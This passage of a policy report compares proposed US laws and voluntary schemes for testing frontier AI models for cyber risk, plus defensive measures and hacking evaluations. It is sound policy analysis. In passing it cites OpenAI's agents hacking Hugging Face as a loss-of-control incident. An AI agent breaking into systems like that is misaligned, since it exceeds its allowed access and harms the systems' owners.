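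The July version would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, and its summary lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as targets. Trahan has since released a revised version that leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. It still sets no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally signed on, although Trahan says the two are still talking.

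### What Anthropic now proposes

Anthropic supports binding federal rules, but with tighter limits on the government's power to stop a model. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had circulated in Congress. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals that Anthropic had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

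Commerce could block a model only with a federal court's approval, and only for an imminent risk of harm on roughly the scale in the FRONTIER Act. The Transformer article *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. The court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

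Hashim sees a company protecting itself after how the administration treated it. That seems a fair reading, and the motive is understandable given the events of June. A judge would have made the government explain its actions. But even a week may be too long to wait for a court ruling when a model can write exploits in hours, and the draft has no faster option like the provisional orders FRONTIER would allow.

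The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, and it would never let Commerce set standards for the evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested future proposals would address some of the other objections.

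### Stronger bills and the Senate draft

Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, have gone furthest with the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release, and also before the companies' own staff used them. The check before staff use would have applied to Anthropic's early internal use of Mythos Preview. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. To address harm to people who had no say in a release, the bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

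Its greatest weakness is the timetable. Hashim and colleagues report that the emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most other measures would apply only after 18 months. By comparison, about two months after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, based on evaluations by independent verification organisations. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising the Trump administration's current practice.

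In September, senators from both parties were working on a separate draft bill. It would impose a duty of care, allowing the Commerce Secretary to ask developers to prove they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Judging by its name, the AI Kill Switch Act also seems to focus more on stopping models than on testing them.

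In the table, a dash does not mean that a bill has no rule on the point.

| Bill | Who is covered | Who tests | What is disclosed | Can government block release? | Penalties | Start | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's bill | Models with dangerous capabilities | NSA; infrastructure operators in a test-bed | Model access to NSA; entry in a registry; incidents voluntarily | No | At least $100,000 a day, after 7 days to comply | No delay stated for access; registry within 90 days | No override in the testing provisions |
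| FRONTIER Act, July | Developers using over 10²⁶ operations, with duties rising by size | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Safety frameworks, model reports, audits, incidents | Yes, by temporary emergency order | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an order | Rules within 180 days; frameworks and audits after a year | Overrides similar state duties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | — | Independent verifiers | — | Yes | — | — | Keeps stronger state laws |
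| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety frameworks, incidents | Yes | Civil penalties; liability to third parties | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | — | Yes; every release needs approval | — | — | Keeps stronger state laws |
| Senate draft, September | AI developers | — | Proof of reasonable care, on request | Yes | — | — | Overrides state AI laws |

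### Disclosure or approval

Some supporters would require only disclosure. In September, a group of senators proposed that the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. Such a measure costs developers relatively little and doesn't let officials block a release. It addresses the complaint that only the developer knows what its model can do. It does much less to protect bank customers, because a developer could truthfully report that its model writes excellent exploits and still release it.

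Approval deals with that problem by changing what happens if the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, the developer has to wait. The release goes ahead under the July version of FRONTIER unless the Secretary finds an imminent danger, and under Anthropic's draft unless a judge agrees to stop it. The choice depends on which mistake does more harm. An agency that is slow to approve a model may keep a useful tool from the people who patch software, while one that misses a danger lets attackers have the model too. Early access for defenders reduces the harm from waiting, so an approval requirement is easier to justify if it comes with something like Warner's test-bed.

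For cyber risk, the power to impose conditions on a model's release may be more useful than the power to block it. A regulator might, for example, allow a release once the makers of widely used software have had access to the model for a month. FRONTIER's power to restrict a model might support such an order, but only if the risk were both imminent and catastrophic.

### Government testers or private auditors

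Supporters of private verification argue that the government should set the goal and let specialists work out how to check that it is met. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that Congress should not simply fund CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don’t exist yet". Policy Gradients, a policy newsletter, traces the idea of private verification to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, in which licensed private regulators would compete to meet objectives set by the government. The newsletter argues that developers would avoid slow or incompetent auditors, and that the threat of losing a licence would keep auditors rigorous.

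The weakness of this argument is that developers choose their own auditors, and may prefer a fast one because it is good at its job or because it asks few questions. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI made this criticism of Anthropic's draft, under which evaluators could certify themselves. He expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". FRONTIER's July text has better protections. Commerce would license only verifiers it found independent of the AI industry, and could revoke a licence if the models they had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The head of Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the verifiers remained independent. These protections should help, but revoking a licence may come too late if the first sign of a bad audit is a successful attack.

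Government evaluators would not depend on developers for their next contract. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes permanent examiners inside AI companies, modelled partly on the federal oversight of large financial institutions. Federal agencies would first sort models into hazard levels, as they do with nuclear facilities, and set required safeguards for each level. Bankers know this arrangement well, and they know that examiners who stay for years can come to see things as the company does. The proposal would also need far more skilled testers than the government now has. A sensible compromise might be for private auditors to check companies' procedures while the government, which can use classified knowledge of real attacks, tests models' hacking ability.

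### What the new Congress could pass

None of these bills is close to becoming law. By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Bills that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

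Democrats will then control Congress, which improves the prospects of the stricter bills. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is in line to chair it. In October she set out six principles for AI legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Public opinion also favours action. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans want the country to set safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But people can want guardrails without wanting a licensing regime, so the poll is weak evidence of which bill voters would choose.

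Even with a Democratic majority, any bill will need substantial Republican support to become law. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Trump still opposed federal legislation when he announced the Joint Commitment in September. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and only one of them is a Republican.

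Published safety frameworks, incident reporting and outside audits are probably the measures most likely to attract that support. They appeared in the July FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican sponsors, and they resemble what six large companies have promised the White House. Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert quoted by Newsweek, sees bipartisan support for safety requirements and thinks regulation might take the form of this kind of independent testing and reporting. Trump could sign a bill limited to these measures more easily than one creating a licensing system, because it would make existing promises enforceable. The bill could still fail over state law, because the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September opposes replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards, while the administration wants fewer state laws.

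## The case for voluntary cooperation

The Trump administration wants to know what frontier models can do before they are released, but it prefers to ask developers for access rather than compel them to provide it. Officials and advisers who favoured light regulation softened May's draft executive order before Trump signed it in June. Outside government, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and Kevin Frazier, who runs an AI and law programme at the University of Texas, have made a detailed case for voluntary testing. Two of the largest developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, cooperate voluntarily but now also ask for binding rules.

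### Why a request might work better than a law

Developers have their own reasons to want a warning before criminals use their models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) expect developers to cooperate with the government for fear of a headline like "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". Some recent behaviour fits this expectation. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that it would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

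But OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an unusually strong reason to reassure governments. Reputation restrains a developer less when few people have heard of it, or when nobody can trace an attack to a particular model.

Supporters of cooperation also say it adapts faster than legislation. The agencies finished the voluntary framework about two months after Trump signed the order, as an official confirmed in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Congress has passed none of the main bills, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect long after its passage. This comparison somewhat overstates the framework's advantage, because nonbinding rules that few people can read are quicker to write. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models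 remains hidden*. Congress could also make a law more adaptable by letting an agency update the technical details.

A fixed waiting period can hurt defenders too. Suppose a developer gives its new model to the maker of the upload program on 1 March. The company finds the missing check overnight and publishes a patch a week later, and the small bank installs it around 5 April. If a law made everyone wait 21 days for government testing before using the model, the bank would be exposed until about 26 April. An intruder who got an equally capable model from another source on 10 April would then have 16 days to break in, whereas without the wait the bank would already have installed the patch.

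This is a good argument against a badly designed mandate, but Congress could avoid the problem by letting software makers use the model while the government tests it. Warner's bill does roughly this with its test-bed. The voluntary system is more open to the objection, because its review of up to 30 days comes before trusted partners get access. But it has the advantage of letting a developer shorten or skip the delay if they think it is dangerous.

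Compliance costs are also easier to bear for a company with billions in revenue than for a new competitor, since each would need a safety framework, a yearly audit and lawyers to oversee both. The FRONTIER Act is meant to address this objection by increasing a company's duties with its size. A voluntary system can also favour established companies. Ropes & Gray warn that the choice of trusted partners could give some businesses the best models before their competitors. They also advise developers to examine how officials would handle trade secrets during the review, and a large developer could presumably negotiate better terms.

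Finally, a law that slows only American developers helps foreign ones, though how much depends on what the law requires. A three-week test that runs while the developer prepares its launch causes little delay, whereas an order to stop research could delay a developer by months. Congress could apply a testing rule to any model sold in the United States, as the European Union does in its own market, but this would not stop an attacker from downloading a Chinese open-weight model.

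### A trial period before release

Ball and Frazier published their proposal on 5 May, a month before the executive order. Under it, developers would give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities two or three weeks before general release. CAISI would test them with objective evaluations it had made public. If it concluded that a model would expose infrastructure, local governments or businesses to attack, it would tell CISA immediately.

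CISA's director would then decide whether a "specific significant incident" was likely to occur imminently, the legal condition for using the federal Cyber Response and Recovery Fund. The fund could pay to search for weaknesses and intruders, help fix what was found, and protect networks in both public and private organisations. In return for cooperating, developers would avoid some of the blame if attacks followed. Ball and Frazier give the example of a model with notable hacking abilities released days before an election. The losing side might blame it for tampering even if nobody had used it.

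The proposal connects a test to practical help for the people at risk, which most of the bills in Congress do not. Its weak point is the word "specific", because a new model makes many attacks easier without indicating a particular victim or date. Ball and Frazier think mass release of a strong hacking model would probably qualify anyway, but a cautious CISA director could disagree, and this money would then be unavailable. Two or three weeks is also too short for the small bank to install a patch.

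Ball and Frazier argue for a voluntary system partly because they doubt that the president can impose a compulsory one. President Biden based his testing requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents give defence contracts priority, support the production of critical goods and gather information about industry. Ball and Frazier think none of these powers fits an order to hand over a model for testing. This is a reason for the White House to seek voluntary cooperation, but not a reason for Congress not to pass a law. They also present voluntary testing as the developers' best chance of avoiding a compulsory system, so they are counting on the threat of a mandate to make developers cooperate.

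The executive order adopted voluntary early access, but it replaced the public evaluations that Ball and Frazier wanted with the NSA's classified benchmark, so nobody outside government can criticise the test.

### Letting competitors agree to wait

Antitrust law can impede voluntary restraint because it generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. On 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act, members of both parties introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act to remove this obstacle. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026) describes two exemptions, one for sharing information about AI security risks in good faith and one for jointly delaying or limiting the release of high-risk models after giving written notice. The exemptions would apply only if the companies'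 exclusive purpose was to reduce or investigate the risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop abuses.

The sponsors' main worry is distillation, in which a foreign developer sends an American model millions of queries and uses the answers to train a cheaper rival. But the second exemption would also help a careful developer that would otherwise lose customers to a competitor by waiting two months. The two companies could agree to wait together while software makers patched their products.

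The bill makes joint restraint legal but doesn't require it, so a third company could still refuse and take customers from the other two. Officials would also find it hard to tell why companies had agreed to a delay, because the two months that protect the banks might give a developer with an unfinished model time to catch up.

The bill is compatible with a mandate, and many of its supporters want both. Schiff also sponsors the MONITOR Act, which would require approval for every advanced model, and Obernolte and Trahan are among the cosponsors. Google and Encode, the advocacy group that criticised Anthropic's draft law, both endorsed the bill. Health-ISAC, through which health organisations share threat warnings, also endorsed it and wants hospitals to benefit from what developers learn.

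### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

The best example of voluntary disclosure concerns cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep online banking and private messages secret. These methods rely on problems that are extremely hard to solve without a key. If someone finds a shortcut, every system that relies on that problem becomes weaker, and no single software company can patch them all.

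Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models in recent months. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that use different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers.

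The companies said they promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials closely on what to make public and when. They did not name the affected algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They also restricted access to the findings and began strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

The first announcement came on 2 December, when the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA also issued a separate notice urging operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant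 methods. In that notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two assessments. They may be compatible, since a weakness can endanger secrets that must be kept for decades without putting bank accounts at immediate risk.

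Eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography the same day (Paoletto, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). British and Australian agencies joined the call (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*).

Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and the other worked against a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither affected any system in use. The company seems to have decided whether to publish based on the danger, which is the kind of judgement that advocates of cooperation want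 developers to make.

Under the main bills, Washington might not have learned of this any sooner. The duty to provide access in Warner's bill begins only shortly before a model goes on the market, and these models were unreleased. A mathematical discovery made during testing also doesn't much resemble the safety incidents developers would have to report under the FRONTIER Act. Voluntary disclosure covered a danger that the bills' drafters probably did not have in mind.

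### What supporters of a mandate reply

Outsiders know that these weaknesses exist because the companies and the government chose to say so. Outsiders cannot count the findings that developers have kept to themselves, so they can infer little from one good disclosure about how often developers disclose. Even in this case, the public cannot check whether "promptly" is accurate, because the companies have withheld the dates.

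The secrecy also left other people guessing. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a messy process in which speculation grew more dire, with some people fearing that the financial system was days or weeks from being vulnerable. Anthropic had added to the confusion by publishing unrelated papers on post-quantum methods on 30 November. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy. He fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take down important systems. A statute would not necessarily have helped, since officials can keep a compulsory report secret too, but Congress could require them to tell the operators at risk.

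A voluntary arrangement may also become hard to leave. Two unnamed sources in a Reuters story said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. The NSA was also considering security clearances for such work and a right to see significant findings first, though Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. The agency disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

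If Reuters' sources are right, the companies stopped this research without a published order that set a deadline or allowed an appeal. The July FRONTIER Act would at least put a time limit on an emergency order and let the developer challenge it in court. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that the government should decide how companies do this work, but he calls encryption something of a special case. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts think research controls would harm national security. The argument about foreign competition therefore applies to informal pressure as much as to legislation.

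Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Ropes & Gray point out that a company may hurt its reputation by staying out of a framework that its competitors have joined. Government purchasing can add to the pressure. They cite California's certification scheme for AI suppliers, which covers only companies that sell to the state but could shape what other buyers expect. A developer under this kind of pressure has most of the burdens of a mandate without the right to public criteria or a hearing.

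### What a good record would look like

The case for cooperation would be much stronger if every developer with a covered model submitted it before release, and if at least some of them delayed a launch or improved their safeguards after a bad result. It would also be stronger if a developer refused a request without suffering for it, because this would show that participation is really voluntary. The case would be seriously weakened if even one covered model reached the public without review, or if evidence showed that a company had known of a dangerous ability and kept quiet until an attack exposed it.

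The record of participation so far is incomplete. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that by late June, OpenAI, Google and others were submitting their latest models, while the White House was publicly urging Meta to do the same. Participation was wide, but a large developer could stay out for months, and officials were willing to apply pressure. Nobody outside government can calculate what share of covered models went through review, because the threshold is classified. Officials could make participation easier to track with little effort by announcing, after each major release, whether the model had gone through the process, without publishing the results.

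## The case for strengthening defences rather than regulating models

When a small bank patches a flaw in its upload program, no intruder can use that flaw against it, whichever AI model they have. A rule for American developers, by contrast, affects only intruders who would have used those developers' models. For this reason, some people want public effort to go into defences instead of a system to supervise models. They would require software companies and operators to remove weaknesses, and pay for repairs where nobody else will.

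### Why regulate the targets

Capable models will probably reach attackers even if Congress regulates American developers strictly. One route is distillation. Chris Meserole told a House subcommittee that it can transfer a stronger model's abilities to a copy without the safeguards (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). If someone then releases the copy openly, criminals can use it freely. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, companies with a commercial interest in stopping distillation.

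Attackers may not need the best model. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) compared AI agents that searched for one kind of software flaw. With good guidance on what to look for, an open model found as much as a closed one at a quarter of the cost. Skilled attackers can write such guidance too, although this was a narrow task.

Many intruders don't need a new flaw. TrustedSec's *Mythos, memory loss, and the part infosec keeps missing* argues that most organisations have a bigger problem with stolen passwords, phishing, known vulnerabilities and networks that let an intruder move around freely. If an employee of the small bank types a password into a fake login page, the intruder gets in without an exploit. AI can help criminals write the fake page, but a second login check would stop many of them whether or not they used AI.

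*Escaping the Quicksand* (Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod, 2026) describes insecure software as a market failure, in which companies gain by selling new systems quickly while the risks fall largely on users and society. Supporters of a mandate make the same complaint about AI developers. In *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes*, the security expert Schneier (2026) applies similar reasoning to the November failures at Microsoft, several banks and the Federal Aviation Administration, and attributes them neither to cyberattacks nor, apparently, to AI.

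The government already has most of the legal power it needs to make banks strengthen their defences. Supervisors can order a bank to correct weak security, fine it, and examine some of the outside companies that process its data. In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Capital One $80 million over failings that preceded a large data breach. Officials could use the same powers to demand faster patching without waiting for Congress. The argument is weaker for water utilities and hospitals, which no federal agency supervises as closely.

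### Whether the danger is real

Some supporters of this position take the danger seriously. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI as humanlike. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to be the main approach to catastrophic risks. They think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things worse. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), written after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan place themselves between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

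Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think that automated searches for flaws help attackers at least as much as defenders, and that cheap AI coding produces ever more software to attack. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, is more hopeful. He sees a "real opportunity" to fix many of the internet's hidden bugs, American Banker reported.

Others think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Alex Stamos called its framing a "marketing schtick" and compared it to announcing the nuclear bomb in a cute cartoon. When the security firm Aisle gave small, cheap open-weight models the flaws Anthropic had showcased, the models "recovered much of the same analysis". Aisle's founder, Stanislav Fort, concluded that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model". But Aisle's test began with flaws Mythos Preview had already found, and explaining a known flaw is easier than finding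 it in millions of lines of code. In *A reasoned take on Mythos for security leaders*, Kudelski Security expects no "vulnerability apocalypse" in the foreseeable future, partly because attackers could already find such flaws with skill and existing tools.

Both sides have a commercial interest in this debate. Anthropic benefits if customers believe its model is uniquely powerful, and security firms benefit if customers believe that the firms' products matter more.

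Anthropic was keeping most of Project Glasswing's findings secret until someone had patched the flaws, so a low public count was to be expected. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the firm VulnCheck could at first tie only one publicly catalogued flaw to the project. That seemed to favour the sceptics, but later results were harder to dismiss. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier AI had found seven times as many flaws in its products in one month as the company usually finds, Resilient Cyber reported. Cloudflare tested Mythos on 50 of its own code repositories and called it "not just a refinement of what came before".

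The security company XBOW found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave similar hacking ability to anyone with a ChatGPT subscription, according to Resilient Cyber. This undermines the idea that Anthropic had something unique, but it increases the danger because more people have access. The finding therefore supports those who accept the danger and expect it to spread, rather than those who call it marketing. Mike Masnick of Techdirt heard from people in the industry that Mythos was useful but "not magical". He placed the truth between hype and due caution, which fits the evidence reasonably well. The sceptics' usual advice about passwords and old flaws would be worth following even if they were wrong about the models.

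### Liability for insecure software

Software licences usually disclaim responsibility for a customer's losses. If an intruder steals $5 million from a bank through a flaw in its upload program, the company that left the flaw there for twenty years may pay nothing. Under a liability law, the bank could recover its losses if the company had failed to take reasonable care. This would give the company a good reason to pay for an AI search of its code before someone else ran one. The Biden administration proposed such a law in 2023, with protection from liability for companies that followed secure development practices.

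Liability works better for software vendors than for AI developers, because investigators can more easily identify the program an intruder exploited than the AI model the intruder used.

Reasonable care would be hard to define. Failing to find a flaw that human reviewers missed for twenty years may seem excusable in 2025 but negligent in 2027, once a model can find it in a night. A small software company might also go bankrupt before paying the bank, so the law would probably have to require insurance. Volunteers who give their code away could hardly accept the same duty as a company that sells it, so the duty would have to fall on the seller of the finished product.

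### Paying for open-source repairs

Commercial products contain a great deal of open-source code, which a few volunteers often maintain. AI has made flaws in this code much easier to find, but people still have to check and fix them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. By 22 May 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports, but only 97 fixes had gone into the software. Anthropic blamed a shortage of people to check the findings.

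Public money could pay for reviewers and maintainers. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to identify grants for research on detecting vulnerabilities with AI. But more detection will mostly add to the backlog of unfixed vulnerabilities unless someone also pays for repairs.

Repairing flaws is worth much more if the supply of them is limited, and *Cybersecurity after Mythos* argues that it is. Mythos found one 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and several hundred flaws in Firefox. If the supply were endless, one would expect Mythos to find a thousand such flaws in OpenBSD. The argument is plausible for old, stable code but weaker for software that changes every week, since each change can add new flaws.

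### Memory-safe languages

The upload program is vulnerable because it is written in a language, such as C, that lets programs write past the end of the memory they have reserved. Memory-safe languages such as Rust normally prevent this. If a typical Rust program lacked the same check, an overlong file name would make it stop with an error but would not give the intruder control of the server.

Meserole suggests using AI agents to rewrite old software in such languages. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think that there is too much software in use to replace all of it, and that other kinds of flaws would soon become the main problem. AI makes the rewriting cheaper, but every operator would still have to test and install the new software.

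A partial rewrite also leaves a weak point where the new code meets the old. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* uses agents to look for flaws at this boundary, where Rust code calls C or C++ code. Almost none of the agents' reports were false alarms.

### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A test shows that a program handled the inputs somebody tried, while a proof can cover every input up to a given size, far more than anyone could test. Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Researchers achieved a famous result by proving that seL4, an operating system core of only about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires.

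On 22 October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had produced proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project and already had fuzz tests, which use random inputs. The researchers turned each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, the version that a computer runs. Claude then wrote a proof of the statement, and the proof checker Rocq verified the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

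The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where the tests pass data into the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. The work took a few weeks, during which Claude also found and patched flaws. The Russian technology site OpenNET (2026) counts hundreds of fixes and mentions a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The flaw in the upload program was of the same kind.

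A proof of this kind for the upload program would rule out a break-in through an overlong file name, but it would not cover any part of the program that the tested entry point never uses. The proofs also assume that the program does one thing at a time, and they rely on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most bank servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. The restriction to RISC-V may not last, because *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what the security firm Zellic believes is the first published proof covering a complete Linux program on x86.

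More seriously, a program can be insecure without crashing. The upload program could show one customer another's documents while still running normally and satisfying the proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. To rule out such bugs, someone must first write down who is allowed to see what.

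Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof checker cannot check whether the mathematical model matches the real software, or whether the specification expresses what people want. In a benchmark they cite, frontier models' formal descriptions of real systems scored nearly 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the actual code. Anthropic's method avoids much of the risk of a mismatch between model and software because it works on the compiled program itself, but its model of the processor and the operating system must still be right.

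Mistakes also occur in the parts of a system that a proof doesn't cover. Symbolic Software (2026) criticised the makers of a formally verified cryptographic library that had produced wrong results because of a bug in a component it depended on. A bank whose encryption fails is exposed whether the bug is in the library or the component.

For now, proofs are best suited to small, widely used pieces of software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends codebases under 200,000 lines as the lower-risk choice, along with a concrete plan for getting people to adopt the verified version.

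### Old systems and small operators

Better software protects only those who install it. *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees* (Ellis, 2026) describes an airport computer that still runs Windows XP because nobody has updated one of its programs, which depends on something older than the iPhone. An attacker can adopt a new model in an afternoon, while the airport may need a budget, a contractor and a committee's approval to replace one machine. Hurrying is also risky. *Why Everything Is Suddenly Breaking All at Once* (Thompson, 2026) blames rushed software fixes for some of the recent failures, although Schneier considers the November outages unrelated.

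Small operators of water systems, hospitals and power networks are in the worst position. Meserole warns that many were not worth a skilled attacker's time before, but that automation will change this. They often lack the money and staff to patch their systems, so a legal duty to do so without funding would lead to fines more often than repairs. Liability and new programming languages would also take years to have much effect, so a policy that relied on defences alone would leave these operators exposed in the meantime.

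### Disclosure without approval

Even operators who expect nothing from model regulation need to know which attacks models will make possible. A hospital that plans to replace an old system in 2029 might do it in 2027 if it knew that models could already break into that system. Narayanan and Kapoor want reducing uncertainty to be a major policy goal, and a duty to report models' capabilities would help. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames the recent failures in AI companies' tests on faulty test environments that years-old security standards could have prevented, but still thinks Congress could plausibly require incident reporting. Meserole takes no position on legislation but wants existing channels to carry warnings that defenders can act on, rather than more reports. A testing mandate can also fit a policy of strengthening defences, if operators receive the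 results and the testing does not delay the model's release.

An approval requirement does not fit this argument, because it makes sense only if withholding a model keeps an equally capable one from attackers for a useful time. If attackers could get one elsewhere almost at once, approval would only make defenders wait for a tool they could be using. But if attackers would need six months to catch up, a two-month delay in release could give defenders with early access a useful head start. The case against approval therefore depends on how fast capability spreads.

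## How well frontier models can attack computer systems

In April 2026, the best model could take over a weakly defended practice network in three attempts out of ten. By November, two models could break into a better-protected one in every run they completed. Neither network had security staff trying to stop the intruder. Models have also become far better at writing exploits, but it is less clear how much better they have become at finding flaws.

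### Short hacking puzzles

The simplest test is a "capture the flag" puzzle. Testers hide a short piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it gets the text out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. No model could complete the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The score is an average of five runs, each limited to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write.

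Once the best models solve nearly all the puzzles in a test, it is no longer useful for measuring how much later models improve. Meserole told the House subcommittee in June that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from professional-level competitions.

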